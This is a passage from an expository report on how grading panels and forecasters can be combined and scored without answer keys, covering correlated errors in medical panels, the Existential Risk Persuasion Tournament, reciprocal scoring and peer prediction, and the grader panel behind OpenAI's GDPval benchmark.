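The study also shows that acting on a single objection, the rule that suits a search for flaws, produces more false alarms. In Sweden, a single reader found 3.1 cancers and flagged 36.3 women per thousand examinations. Pairs found 3.4 and flagged 47.8, or almost 40 additional false alarms for each additional cancer. This is workable in the Swedish programme because every flagged case then goes to a consensus discussion.

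### Errors that doctors share

Unlike the three doctors in the earlier calculation, real doctors don't err independently, because some tumours are hard for everybody to see. If the five radiologists in Wolf and colleagues' test had been equally skilled and had erred independently, a simple majority would have caught about 91% of cancers and recalled about 21% of healthy women. The actual groups of five could catch 86.1% of cancers with no reduction in false alarms, or reduce false alarms to 22.6% without catching more cancers.

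In a more recent experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who diagnosed cancer without AI help were right 67.8% of the time on average. A majority vote of three people that accurate would be right 75.6% of the time if their errors were independent. The paper's simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time, so shared errors eliminated about two thirds of the possible gain.

For averages, such as a mean score, a formula gives the size of the loss. Let the variance be the spread of one person's errors (the average squared error, if the errors average out to zero), and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. Then the average of k people's judgments has

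variance of the average = variance × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the k judgments. That variance is made up of k individual variances, plus r times one person's variance for each of the k(k − 1) pairs of people, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by k to get an average divides its variance by k². If r is 0, the result is one person's variance divided by k, which shrinks towards zero as people join. If r is above 0, it shrinks only towards r times one person's variance, however many people join.

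The table shows how much of one person's error variance is left.

| Correlation between errors | 3 people | 10 people | 100 people | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 51% | 50% |

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand graders together are only slightly more accurate than three independent ones. After the first few graders, adding someone who makes different mistakes usually helps more than adding another person like those already on the panel.

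Shared errors also undermine the rule of taking the more confident person's answer. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat simulated pairs that followed this rule. It worked on questions that most people got right, but did worse than the better individual on questions that most people got wrong, because people's confidence followed how common their answer was rather than whether it was correct. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* reports the same pattern among medical experts who judged a case twice and contradicted themselves. Keeping the more confident diagnosis improved accuracy on cases that most experts got right and worsened it on cases that most got wrong. In Blanchard's study, family doctors' confidence predicted their accuracy on written cases, but not when actors played the patients. A panel shouldn't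 let its most confident grader decide unless it has checked that confidence predicts accuracy on that kind of item.

### Adding AI models to a group of physicians

If shared errors limit a group, adding a member who makes different errors should help. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* by pooling physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 Human Dx cases. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases, but the physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a case or two. A grading panel whose members have short records could make the same practical compromise, since it may be able to estimate the accuracy of a kind of grader when it can't estimate any individual's.

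Four of the five models beat the average physician, but adding one physician still improved every model. Even the weakest model generally helped the physicians a little. A group of physicians usually gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when they were wrong. A model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those misses, and a pooled group of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. So a second model would probably have added less than its accuracy suggests. Similar overlap among AI reviewers matters when they check a long paper.

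The advantage may not last as models improve, since Zöller and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, an AI system alone scored 90% and clinicians with traditional resources scored 75%. Clinicians who worked with the AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on who gave an opinion first. Neither score differed significantly from the AI's, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on it. The clinicians made the final decisions, so the trial did not test a weighted vote. Still, one would expect this result when the weaker member of a pair can overrule a much stronger one.

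### One specialist among many generalists

A panel can often draw on one specialist and many generalists, and how it combines their scores can matter more than how many generalists it adds. Suppose the specialist's scores have an error variance of 1 and each generalist's have an error variance of 4. The generalists' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another and are independent of the specialist's. By the formula, the error variance of the generalists' average score can't fall below 2, twice the specialist's, however many of them the panel adds.

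Now let nine generalists join the specialist.

| Method of combining | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 1.00 |
| Average of all ten people | 1.81 |
| Average of the nine generalists | 2.22 |
| Average of two scores: the specialist's and the generalists' mean | 0.81 |
| Best possible weights (69% for the specialist) | 0.69 |

Giving one specialist and nine generalists equal weight is much worse than asking the specialist alone, because the generalists get 90% of the weight and share many errors. Averaging the generalists first and then giving the specialist half the weight is better than asking the specialist alone, and it doesn't require records of anyone's accuracy. This stops being an improvement if the error variance of the generalists' average is more than three times the specialist's. The generalists also stop helping if the same things mislead them and the specialist.

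Majority voting makes the same problem worse, because it gives an informed grader's verdict no more weight than a guess. If generalists are right 60% of the time and err independently, it takes about 40 of them for a majority to match one specialist who is right 90% of the time. If their errors are correlated, they may never match the specialist, however many there are. In a visual search experiment, whose abstract MindBlog (2017) reproduces, groups gained less from a simple majority vote than from averaging members' confidence. The researchers expect this difference to matter in any task where a few members know much more than the others and it isn't always the same few.

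### Where grading AI work differs

Researchers could collect 92 readings of each mammogram because a radiologist only looks at a handful of images and decides whether to recall the patient. A panel with two or three readers on a long proof is at the left-hand edge of the table of correlated errors. Another reader would still help a lot at that size, but is hard to find.

Open-ended diagnosis also has an advantage over grading because it allows many more possible answers. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders. Physicians who are wrong tend to name different diseases, while those who are right name the same one, so the correct answer can rank first even when most of the group missed it. Graders who must say "correct" or "incorrect" all give the same wrong answer when they err. Asking each grader to name the first faulty step would probably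 make the wrong answers more varied, but someone would then have to judge whether two graders had described the same fault.

Doctors also share years of general training, which may be why specialists were only slightly better than other doctors on the Human Dx cases. Mathematics and other research fields are much more fragmented. A generalist grading proofs in an unfamiliar subfield may do worse than a coin toss on the ones that are polished but wrong, which matter most. If each generalist independently has a 60% chance of accepting such a proof, the majority of a panel of three will accept it 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of about 40 will accept it 90% of the time.

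The quorum rule could fix this. If generalists accept 90% of sound proofs and 60% of flawed ones, a large panel could reject most flawed proofs by requiring 75% acceptance. But someone first has to measure those two rates on proofs whose correctness is known.

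## How forecasters are scored when outcomes are not available

Forecasters face the same problem as graders whenever a question takes decades to resolve. Nobody can yet score a 2022 forecast of the risk of human extinction by 2100, for example. To get around this, researchers have checked whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whom to trust on long-term ones, and have scored forecasters against each other instead of against outcomes.

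### Short-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

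The institute reports how people did on those 38 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. On a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

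Averaging forecasts mattered more than choosing between superforecasters and experts, since both groups had already passed some kind of selection. The median of all participants' forecasts was about 1 standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, which would put it at about the 84th percentile on a bell curve.

However, individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the fact that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

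AI was the main exception, because it progressed faster than almost anyone expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
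| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts missed by less than the superforecasters' on AI, but by more on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also forecast nearly twice as much carbon dioxide capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high.

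The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters on both the AI and climate questions. They were more accurate on AI, but the superforecasters were more accurate on climate. The experts' better results on AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid progress more than superior knowledge. Someone deciding which group to trust would have chosen differently depending on which of these two sets of questions they used.

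### Whether a record carries over to questions nobody can check

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

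This result is weaker than it may seem. A correlation of this kind shows whether accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates of risk than others, but not whether they are closer to the truth. If the best forecasters' estimates were all near the correct figure and the worst forecasters' were scattered widely on both sides of it, the correlation could still be zero. Thirty-eight questions are also a short record, and many of them rewarded people for expecting no change, which isn't much preparation for judging an unprecedented event.

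The tournament's main disagreement was that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, moved neither side much. Their short-term forecasts couldn't settle the disagreement either, because both groups were about equally accurate.

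Grading panels can test graders on items similar to the ones they can't check, because an unverified proof can closely resemble a verified one in subject, length and style. Forecasting tournaments lack this advantage, since long-term forecasts inherently differ from short-term ones. A grader's record on short questions with a single numerical answer would be much less useful, because noticing a gap in a long argument is a different skill from recognizing a wrong number.

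The panel also needs to compare graders with a simple rule, as the institute did. If 80% of the test items are sound, a grader who approves everything is right 80% of the time, so one who is right 85% of the time is only slightly better.

### How reciprocal scoring works

One of the tournament's questions about 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will resolve based on Bostrom's opinion, so participants had to predict how he would judge.

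*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general four-step method for questions that never resolve. The method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's answers when the truth is unavailable.

1. The organisers recruit people with strong accuracy records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate with each other.
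2. Everybody works on the same question. Members of a group can share research and argue among themselves.
3. Each person submits a forecast. The prize for it shrinks with the squared distance between that forecast and the other group's median.
4. The organisers calculate the medians, pay the prizes and combine the two groups' forecasts.

Suppose two groups score the same proof from 0 to 1, and graders earn more the closer they are to the other group's median. If that median is 0.9, a grader who said 0.75 has a squared distance of 0.0225, while one who said 0.25 has a squared distance of 0.4225 and earns much less. Neither knew the median in advance, so they had to predict it. A grader's own conclusion after careful work is usually the best clue to what other careful graders will conclude, so the method can reward honest effort.

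Karger and colleagues support this with a mathematical model in which each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased clue about the true value, and more effort makes the clue more precise. She does worse the further her report is from the truth and from the other forecasters' average, and the more effort she spends. Her best report is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. In the model, both equal her own clue, so she reports it honestly. A larger prize makes her work harder.

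The model assumes that forecasters have no expectations before they see their clues, but graders do. Suppose all the graders know that solutions from a certain AI system deserve 0.8 on average. One grader's own reading of a solution suggests 0.4, and she trusts that reading as much as the average, so her honest estimate is 0.6. The other graders also started from 0.8, so she expects their scores to be closer to 0.8 than hers and raises her own to match. They reason the same way and move their scores toward 0.8 too.

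In a large group that reasons like this, the share of the grader's clue that reaches her final score is

share = w / (1 + m(1 − w))

where w is the weight that the clue deserves in an honest estimate (here 0.5) and m is how much she cares about matching the others relative to being right. The formula follows from requiring that everybody's best response to a given share is that same share.

| Importance of matching relative to being right (m) | Share of the clue that remains | Score she gives |
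|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.76 |
| Only matching counts | 0% | 0.80 |

A larger prize for matching other graders makes a grader's score less informative. If only matching counts, graders can all give the score they expect from each other, such as 0.8, without reading the solution. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the same incentive to hedge towards what everyone already believes. A panel that uses reciprocal scoring therefore depends on graders who care about being right for its own sake, and it shouldn't make the prize so large that matching becomes their main concern.

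### Testing reciprocal scoring on questions that resolve

To test the method, Karger and colleagues used questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,479 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies, answered ten questions about 30 June. The questions covered COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the price of oil, the stock market, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants gave five figures to show the range of outcomes they expected. The researchers excluded 195 people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284.

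They had randomly assigned these people to three groups, which differed in how people could win one of five $100 prizes. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they went to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters from the ACE tournament answered the same questions, with prizes for accuracy.

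The accuracy scores in the table measure how far each person's middle forecasts were from the truth, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower scores are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise its average.

| Group | People | Median accuracy score | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
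| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

The reciprocal group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001), and its accuracy was almost identical to the Brier group's (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used all five figures from each person, the Brier group did significantly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

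Paying for accuracy in either way closed only about a third of the gap between the control group and the superforecasters. The superforecasters were a selected group and spent three times as long on the questions, so the study doesn't separate their skill from their effort. Still, it suggests that for a panel, whom to hire matters more than how to pay them.

The study also tested an easier version of the method than a panel would use. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters rather than those of people like themselves. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants may have assumed the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would make honest effort the obvious strategy. A grading panel could do the equivalent by paying ordinary graders for predicting an outstanding specialist's verdicts. That could work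 well, but it requires such a specialist to grade at least some of the items.

### Two teams that agreed

A second study by Karger and colleagues had two groups predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 hypothetical policies, such as a federal mask mandate. Over two weeks, they worked alone for the first four days and then with their teammates. Most of these forecasts could never be checked against an outcome, because the government would not adopt the policies as described.

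The two teams' rankings of the policies by how many deaths each would prevent in 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. However, both teams had read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so we would expect them to agree even if those sources were misleading.

One of the forecasts could be checked against an outcome. The combined median for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Later studies supported the teams' forecast that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings would do relatively little. But the teams also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

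After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. Seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Most of these skilled forecasters seem to have been honest, although nobody could check their answers.

### When everybody skims

Reciprocal scoring can reward careless agreement as much as careful agreement. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero without any work, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or build a serious model that gives 500 million. They win a prize if all three give the same answer. Agreement on any of these figures is an equilibrium, because a forecaster who changes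 their answer alone loses the prize.

Their solution is to make sure that one participant, say Anna, always does the work, and that the others know this. Bob and Charlie can then win only by giving 500 million. This also assumes that everybody who works hard expects to reach the same answer, which graders may not expect. The First Proof referees all read carefully and still gave different ratings to some solutions. If careful graders expect to disagree with each other, while skimmers all follow the same cue (for example, approving any well-organized proof), skimming is the safer way to match other graders.

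In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann summarizes, participants played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds, and the researchers showed them the payment for each combination of answers. The players soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more, while a control group that received a fixed payment answered more honestly. The conditions encouraged this result, since the game was repeated and telling the truth took no effort in the control group. A panel could make coordination harder by keeping graders anonymous to each other. It could also require written reasons, as Karger and colleagues recommend, since graders who haven't read a proof will struggle to explain their verdict.

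### The penalty on private knowledge

The most serious problem for a grading panel arises when one grader knows something the others don't. Lehmann describes a game in which two people label the same picture and earn a reward if their labels match. One player recognizes an Iberian lynx but expects her partner not to know the species, so her best answer is just "lynx".

Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has found a useful article in a language that few people read. If she expects the other group to have missed it, she should forecast as though it didn't exist. They propose using large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she can safely use it.

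A panel with two or three readers per item can't rely on this. Suppose a grader has found a subtle flaw in a proof, and each of the two other graders independently had a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance that both missed it is 0.9², or 81%. If she reports the flaw, she will probably disagree with them and lose the reward. She therefore has an incentive to ignore the flaw, even though a lone objection can be the most useful report the panel gets.

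Under these numbers, reporting the flaw is the better bet only when the other group has at least seven people, because the chance that all of them miss it then falls to 48%. Even this assumes that whoever finds the flaw convinces the rest of the group. If the seven don't talk to each other, usually at most one of them will have seen it, and the median verdict will still be that the proof is correct. Adding more graders who don't confer doesn't help. Reciprocal scoring would therefore have worked badly under First Proof's limits on discussion between referees.

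### Scoring graders against a better-informed reader

Flaws are hard to find, but often easy to recognize once somebody has pointed to the faulty step. The two-group design doesn't use this property, but Srinivasan and colleagues propose a prediction market that can. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before making their own. After each turn, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organisers score nearly everybody against the last forecast, which comes from the person with the most information. The last few people receive a flat fee, because the final forecast comes too soon after theirs to be a fair test.

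The payment rewards each person for moving the forecast closer to the final one. If the previous forecast was q, the new one is p and the final one is r, then

payment = r × ln(p / q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a panel currently gives a proof a 90% chance of being correct. One grader finds a gap, explains it and says 20%. She earns 1.72 points if the last grader reads her objection, agrees and says 10%, but loses 1.15 if the last grader isn't persuaded and says 90%. If she keeps quiet and repeats 90%, she earns nothing either way. She therefore does better on average by reporting the gap if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the last grader will accept her objection, even if nobody else has found the gap independently.

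This design makes the verdicts less independent, because each grader reads the earlier ones first, and a confident early mistake could mislead everyone after it. It also needs many participants in sequence. If the market has a 10% chance of closing after each turn, it will have ten participants on average. With only three graders, most or all of them would receive the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that honesty is an equilibrium also assumes that participants are fully rational, begin with the same beliefs, and have information that is independent given the truth.

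Asking each grader for both a verdict and a prediction of how the others will vote can help preserve knowledge that only a few graders have. A grader who has seen a subtle flaw expects most people to miss it, so "flawed" tends to receive more votes than graders predict. An aggregation rule called minimal pivoting doubles the average answer and subtracts the average prediction. If 30% of the graders say a proof is flawed, but on average they expected 15% to say so, the rule gives 45%.

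In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested this rule on seven sets of questions. It beat a plain average on four and lost on three.

### Finding the best forecasters without outcomes

Wang and colleagues' paper is mainly about using peer prediction to choose whose forecasts to rely on, rather than to pay forecasters. They calculated the scores after the forecasts were in. The ACE tournament needed resolved questions to pick its elite forecasters, and this method attempts to do the same without them.

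One of the five scoring formulas that they tested, called correlated agreement, is simple enough to work out by hand. For two graders who judge the same items as correct or incorrect, the score is

score = 2 × (share both mark correct − share expected by chance)

without regard to sign. Like Cohen's kappa, it subtracts agreement due to luck. Two graders who mark the same 90% of items correct score 2 × (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.18. A grader who marks everything correct always scores zero, so skimming in this particular way doesn't pay.

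Wang and colleagues ranked forecasters by such scores. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10% of people or the top ten people, whichever was more. They tried this on 14 data sets: four from the Good Judgment Project's seasons in ACE, three from a later IARPA competition and seven from experiments at MIT. Most data sets had dozens of questions, with between 20 and several hundred answers to each.

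Across the 14 data sets, a plain average of all forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.290. Averaging only the forecasters selected by one of the five formulas gave scores between 0.221 and 0.230, which is 21% to 24% better. The formulas mostly picked the same people. In one ACE season, selecting forecasters by peer scores worked as well as selecting them by actual accuracy would have in hindsight.

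Extremizing is risky when there are no outcomes to tune it with. In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues doubled the log odds of the forecasts, which improved the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.116 on an ACE data set where the majority was right 90% of the time, but worsened it from 0.452 to 0.681 on an MIT data set where the majority was right 58% of the time. Always answering 50% would have given a better score of 0.5 on the MIT data.

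Selecting people by peer scores did worse than the plain average on one of the later IARPA data sets and one of the MIT sets, whichever formula was used. The gains were small on the three IARPA sets where people had made fewer than 40 forecasts each on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scores need enough predictions from each person. They also warn against using them when forecasters confer, or when the forecasters are machine predictors trained with similar data and methods. On a panel, several AI graders, or human graders who all consult the same AI assistant, could therefore receive excellent scores for making the same mistakes.

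When graders are scored by how much more often they agree with each other than chance would predict, a single specialist on a panel of generalists could receive the worst score. Suppose six people grade 100 proofs, of which 70 are sound, 10 are obviously flawed and 20 are polished but wrong. The five generalists catch only the obvious flaws, so each marks 90 proofs correct and is right about 80% of the proofs. The specialist catches every flaw and marks 70 correct. Any two generalists agree on all the proofs, and chance would give 82% agreement, so their score with each other is 0.18. The specialist and a generalist agree on 80% of the proofs, and chance would give 66%, so their score is 0.14. The specialist therefore has the lowest average score on the panel despite grading every proof correctly.

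A panel can't tell from agreement alone whether its graders share their errors in this way.

### A few trusted checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that an organiser who can get even a few trusted evaluations may do better to drop peer prediction. In their simpler scheme, a trusted expert regrades a random sample of items. Graders earn a reward for agreeing with the expert on those items and a flat fee on the rest.

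A hypothetical panel shows why this can require fewer checks. Suppose that reading a proof carefully, instead of skimming it, takes $400 worth of a grader's time. Careful graders agree with the expert 90% of the time and skimmers 60%. If graders earn a $4,000 bonus for agreeing with the expert on a checked item, careful reading raises the expected bonus on that item by 0.3 × $4,000, or $1,200. Careful reading is therefore worth the grader's time if the organiser checks more than one item in three.

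Now suppose that the organiser also pays $4,000 for agreeing with a colleague on each unchecked item, and that all the colleagues skim, relying on the same cue. The skimmers always agree with each other. A careful grader agrees with them 70% of the time, if her few mistakes are ones that they also make. She therefore earns an average of $1,200 less than a skimmer on each unchecked item. Careful reading now pays only if the organiser checks more than two items in three, twice as many as without the peer reward.

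The organiser can check fewer items if it raises the bonus. With a $40,000 bonus, it needs to check only one item in 30 to keep a careful grader's expected bonus at about $1,200 per item. In practice, graders may not trust such a lottery, or may prefer a smaller but certain reward.

Lehmann adds that even a small chance of verification makes honest reporting the best strategy, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which answer maximizes it. Motivating effort is harder, because a small chance of verification also means a small expected reward for hours of reading.

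A laboratory experiment that Lehmann describes supports paying for verified answers. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the true one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from it as clues. Those who bet on the actual answer did the most extra work, those whose reward depended on other participants' answers did less, and those who received a fixed payment did the least. So peer rewards can still be better than none when participants don't coordinate and answers can't be verified.

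Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding people for unverifiable answers and found that the evidence was not yet strong enough to recommend any for practical use. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay. The approach with the most consistent support is to tell people that honesty will maximize their reward, without explaining the formula. That claim may be untrue, and professional graders would probably ask how the formula works.

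For most panels, a flat fee with occasional trusted checks is therefore the more sensible choice. The checks can come from an expert who rereads the item, from proof-checking software where a formal version exists, or from errors the organiser has planted on purpose. Occasional random mistakes by the expert only weaken the incentive, but an expert who is misled by the same polished arguments as the graders would reward the wrong verdicts.

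Spot checks are less useful for ranking graders. If the organiser checks one item in ten, a grader who reads 40 proofs will be scored on only four verdicts, and differences between graders' scores would mostly reflect luck.

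## How GDPval chose and used its specialist graders

OpenAI published GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, in the autumn of 2025. It paid experienced professionals by the hour to compare AI work with human work but, like many organisers of grading panels, had no answer key to check their verdicts against. OpenAI described its panel in enough detail to show what such a panel costs and how much its verdicts can establish.

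### The tasks and the comparisons

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, which gave the benchmark its name. Within them it picked 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on computers. Professionals from those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, often reference files, and the finished product the professional delivered. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples.

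OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the panel graded those. Patwardhan and colleagues say the average task takes a professional about seven hours, but their table of task characteristics lists a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five. The mean is higher than the median because a few tasks take up to 100 hours.

OpenAI had each model attempt each task three times. Three graders from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the human professional's version. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and wrote their reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as better than or as good as the human professional's.

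The tasks were easier to grade than much real work. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained, and warn that high scores would not imply that AI can automate whole professions.

### How OpenAI picked the graders

OpenAI found applicants through LinkedIn and direct outreach. It required fluent English and at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation. It screened résumés, held AI-assisted interviews and gave applicants a questionnaire about their occupation. About 10% of applicants passed, and OpenAI rejected the rest for lack of experience. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and also had to pass a background check, a training course and a quiz.

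None of these steps, as Patwardhan and colleagues describe them, measured how often an applicant judged finished work correctly. Once grading began, staff monitored how long graders took, and reviewers flagged work that looked careless. These checks can catch a grader who skims, but not one who reads carefully and reaches the wrong verdict. OpenAI sometimes paid bonuses for faster work, subject to quality checks.

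OpenAI did select people by performance for another part of the project, reviewing tasks. Its researchers read all the early tasks, promoted the people who wrote the best ones to reviewers, and later promoted the best reviewers to lead reviewers. They could do this because a reader can judge the quality of a task fairly well. A reader can't tell whether a grader's verdict of "model", "human" or "tie" is right just by looking at it. The grader's written reasons help, but checking them properly means grading the item again.

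OpenAI's screening still made sense, because few people outside nursing can assess a care plan. But the ACE results on credentials suggest that experience is weak evidence of which of two experienced nurses grades better.

### What the panel cost

With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, each model required nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. Later comparisons on the same task were presumably faster, since the grader already knew the reference files. The table therefore gives a low estimate, which assumes one hour per comparison at OpenAI's minimum rate of $40, and a higher one, which treats every comparison as a grader's first on that task.

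| | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,980 | 13,860 |
| Hours, low estimate | 1,980 | 13,860 |
| Cost, low estimate | $79,000 | $554,000 |
| Hours, higher estimate | 3,600 | 25,200 |
| Cost, higher estimate | $170,000 | $1.2 million |

Grading one model takes one person at least a year of full-time work. Even the higher cost estimate may be too low, because the $86 is based on median wages for each occupation, and OpenAI recruited people with unusually strong careers. Neither estimate includes recruitment, training or the task writers' time.

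The 1,980 verdicts are enough to measure a model's overall win rate well. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way if the verdicts were independent, but they aren't, because each task gets nine of them. In the worst case, those nine count as only one, and the margin is about 7 points.

Each occupation has only 45 comparisons per model, on five tasks, so the margin of error is at least 15 points and, in the worst case, about 44. A claim that a model has overtaken accountants but not lawyers would need much stronger evidence.

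### What 71% agreement measures

Patwardhan and colleagues report that human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Their measure gives each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they have opposite preferences, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other has a preference. The researchers average these scores over all pairs of graders for each deliverable, then over all deliverables, and get 70.8% agreement.

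When three graders are unanimous, all three pairs agree, and when they split two to one, only one pair does. If there were no ties, an average pairwise agreement of 70.8% would mean that the graders were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split on the other 44%. Graders who chose by coin flip would be unanimous 25% of the time.

Some of the agreement is luck, and there is more of it when a model is weak. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 0.125² + 0.875², or 78%, of deliverables. The table repeats this calculation for the models whose win rates the paper states, again ignoring ties. (The figure for Claude Opus 4.1 includes ties.)

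| Model | Win rate | Agreement expected from luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% |

The last column averages 59%. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, and with 59% as the chance level it comes to (0.708 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.3. This estimate is rough because the 71% also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but it is much less reassuring than 71%. The paper argues that kappa and similar statistics suit its three-step scores less well, but weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores, and one of them would have corrected this measure for chance.

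If each comparison has a right answer, 71% agreement means the graders are right at most 85% of the time on average. If they have the same accuracy a and err independently, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708, which makes a about 82%. If they share errors, their accuracy could be much lower.

Many of the graders' comparisons may have no right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues count subjectivity as one of the benchmark's strengths, because clients also care about structure, style and appearance. The published figures don't show how much of the graders' 29% disagreement comes from taste and how much from error.

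If some of the disagreement between graders is random error, it also pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a model's work is better in 33% of comparisons and graders are right 82% of the time. They will prefer the model in 0.33 × 0.82 + 0.67 × 0.18, or 39%, of comparisons, so the model will look closer to human professionals than it is. The error rate must be lower for weak models, since an 18% error rate would give any model a win rate of at least 18%, and GPT-4o's was 12.5%.

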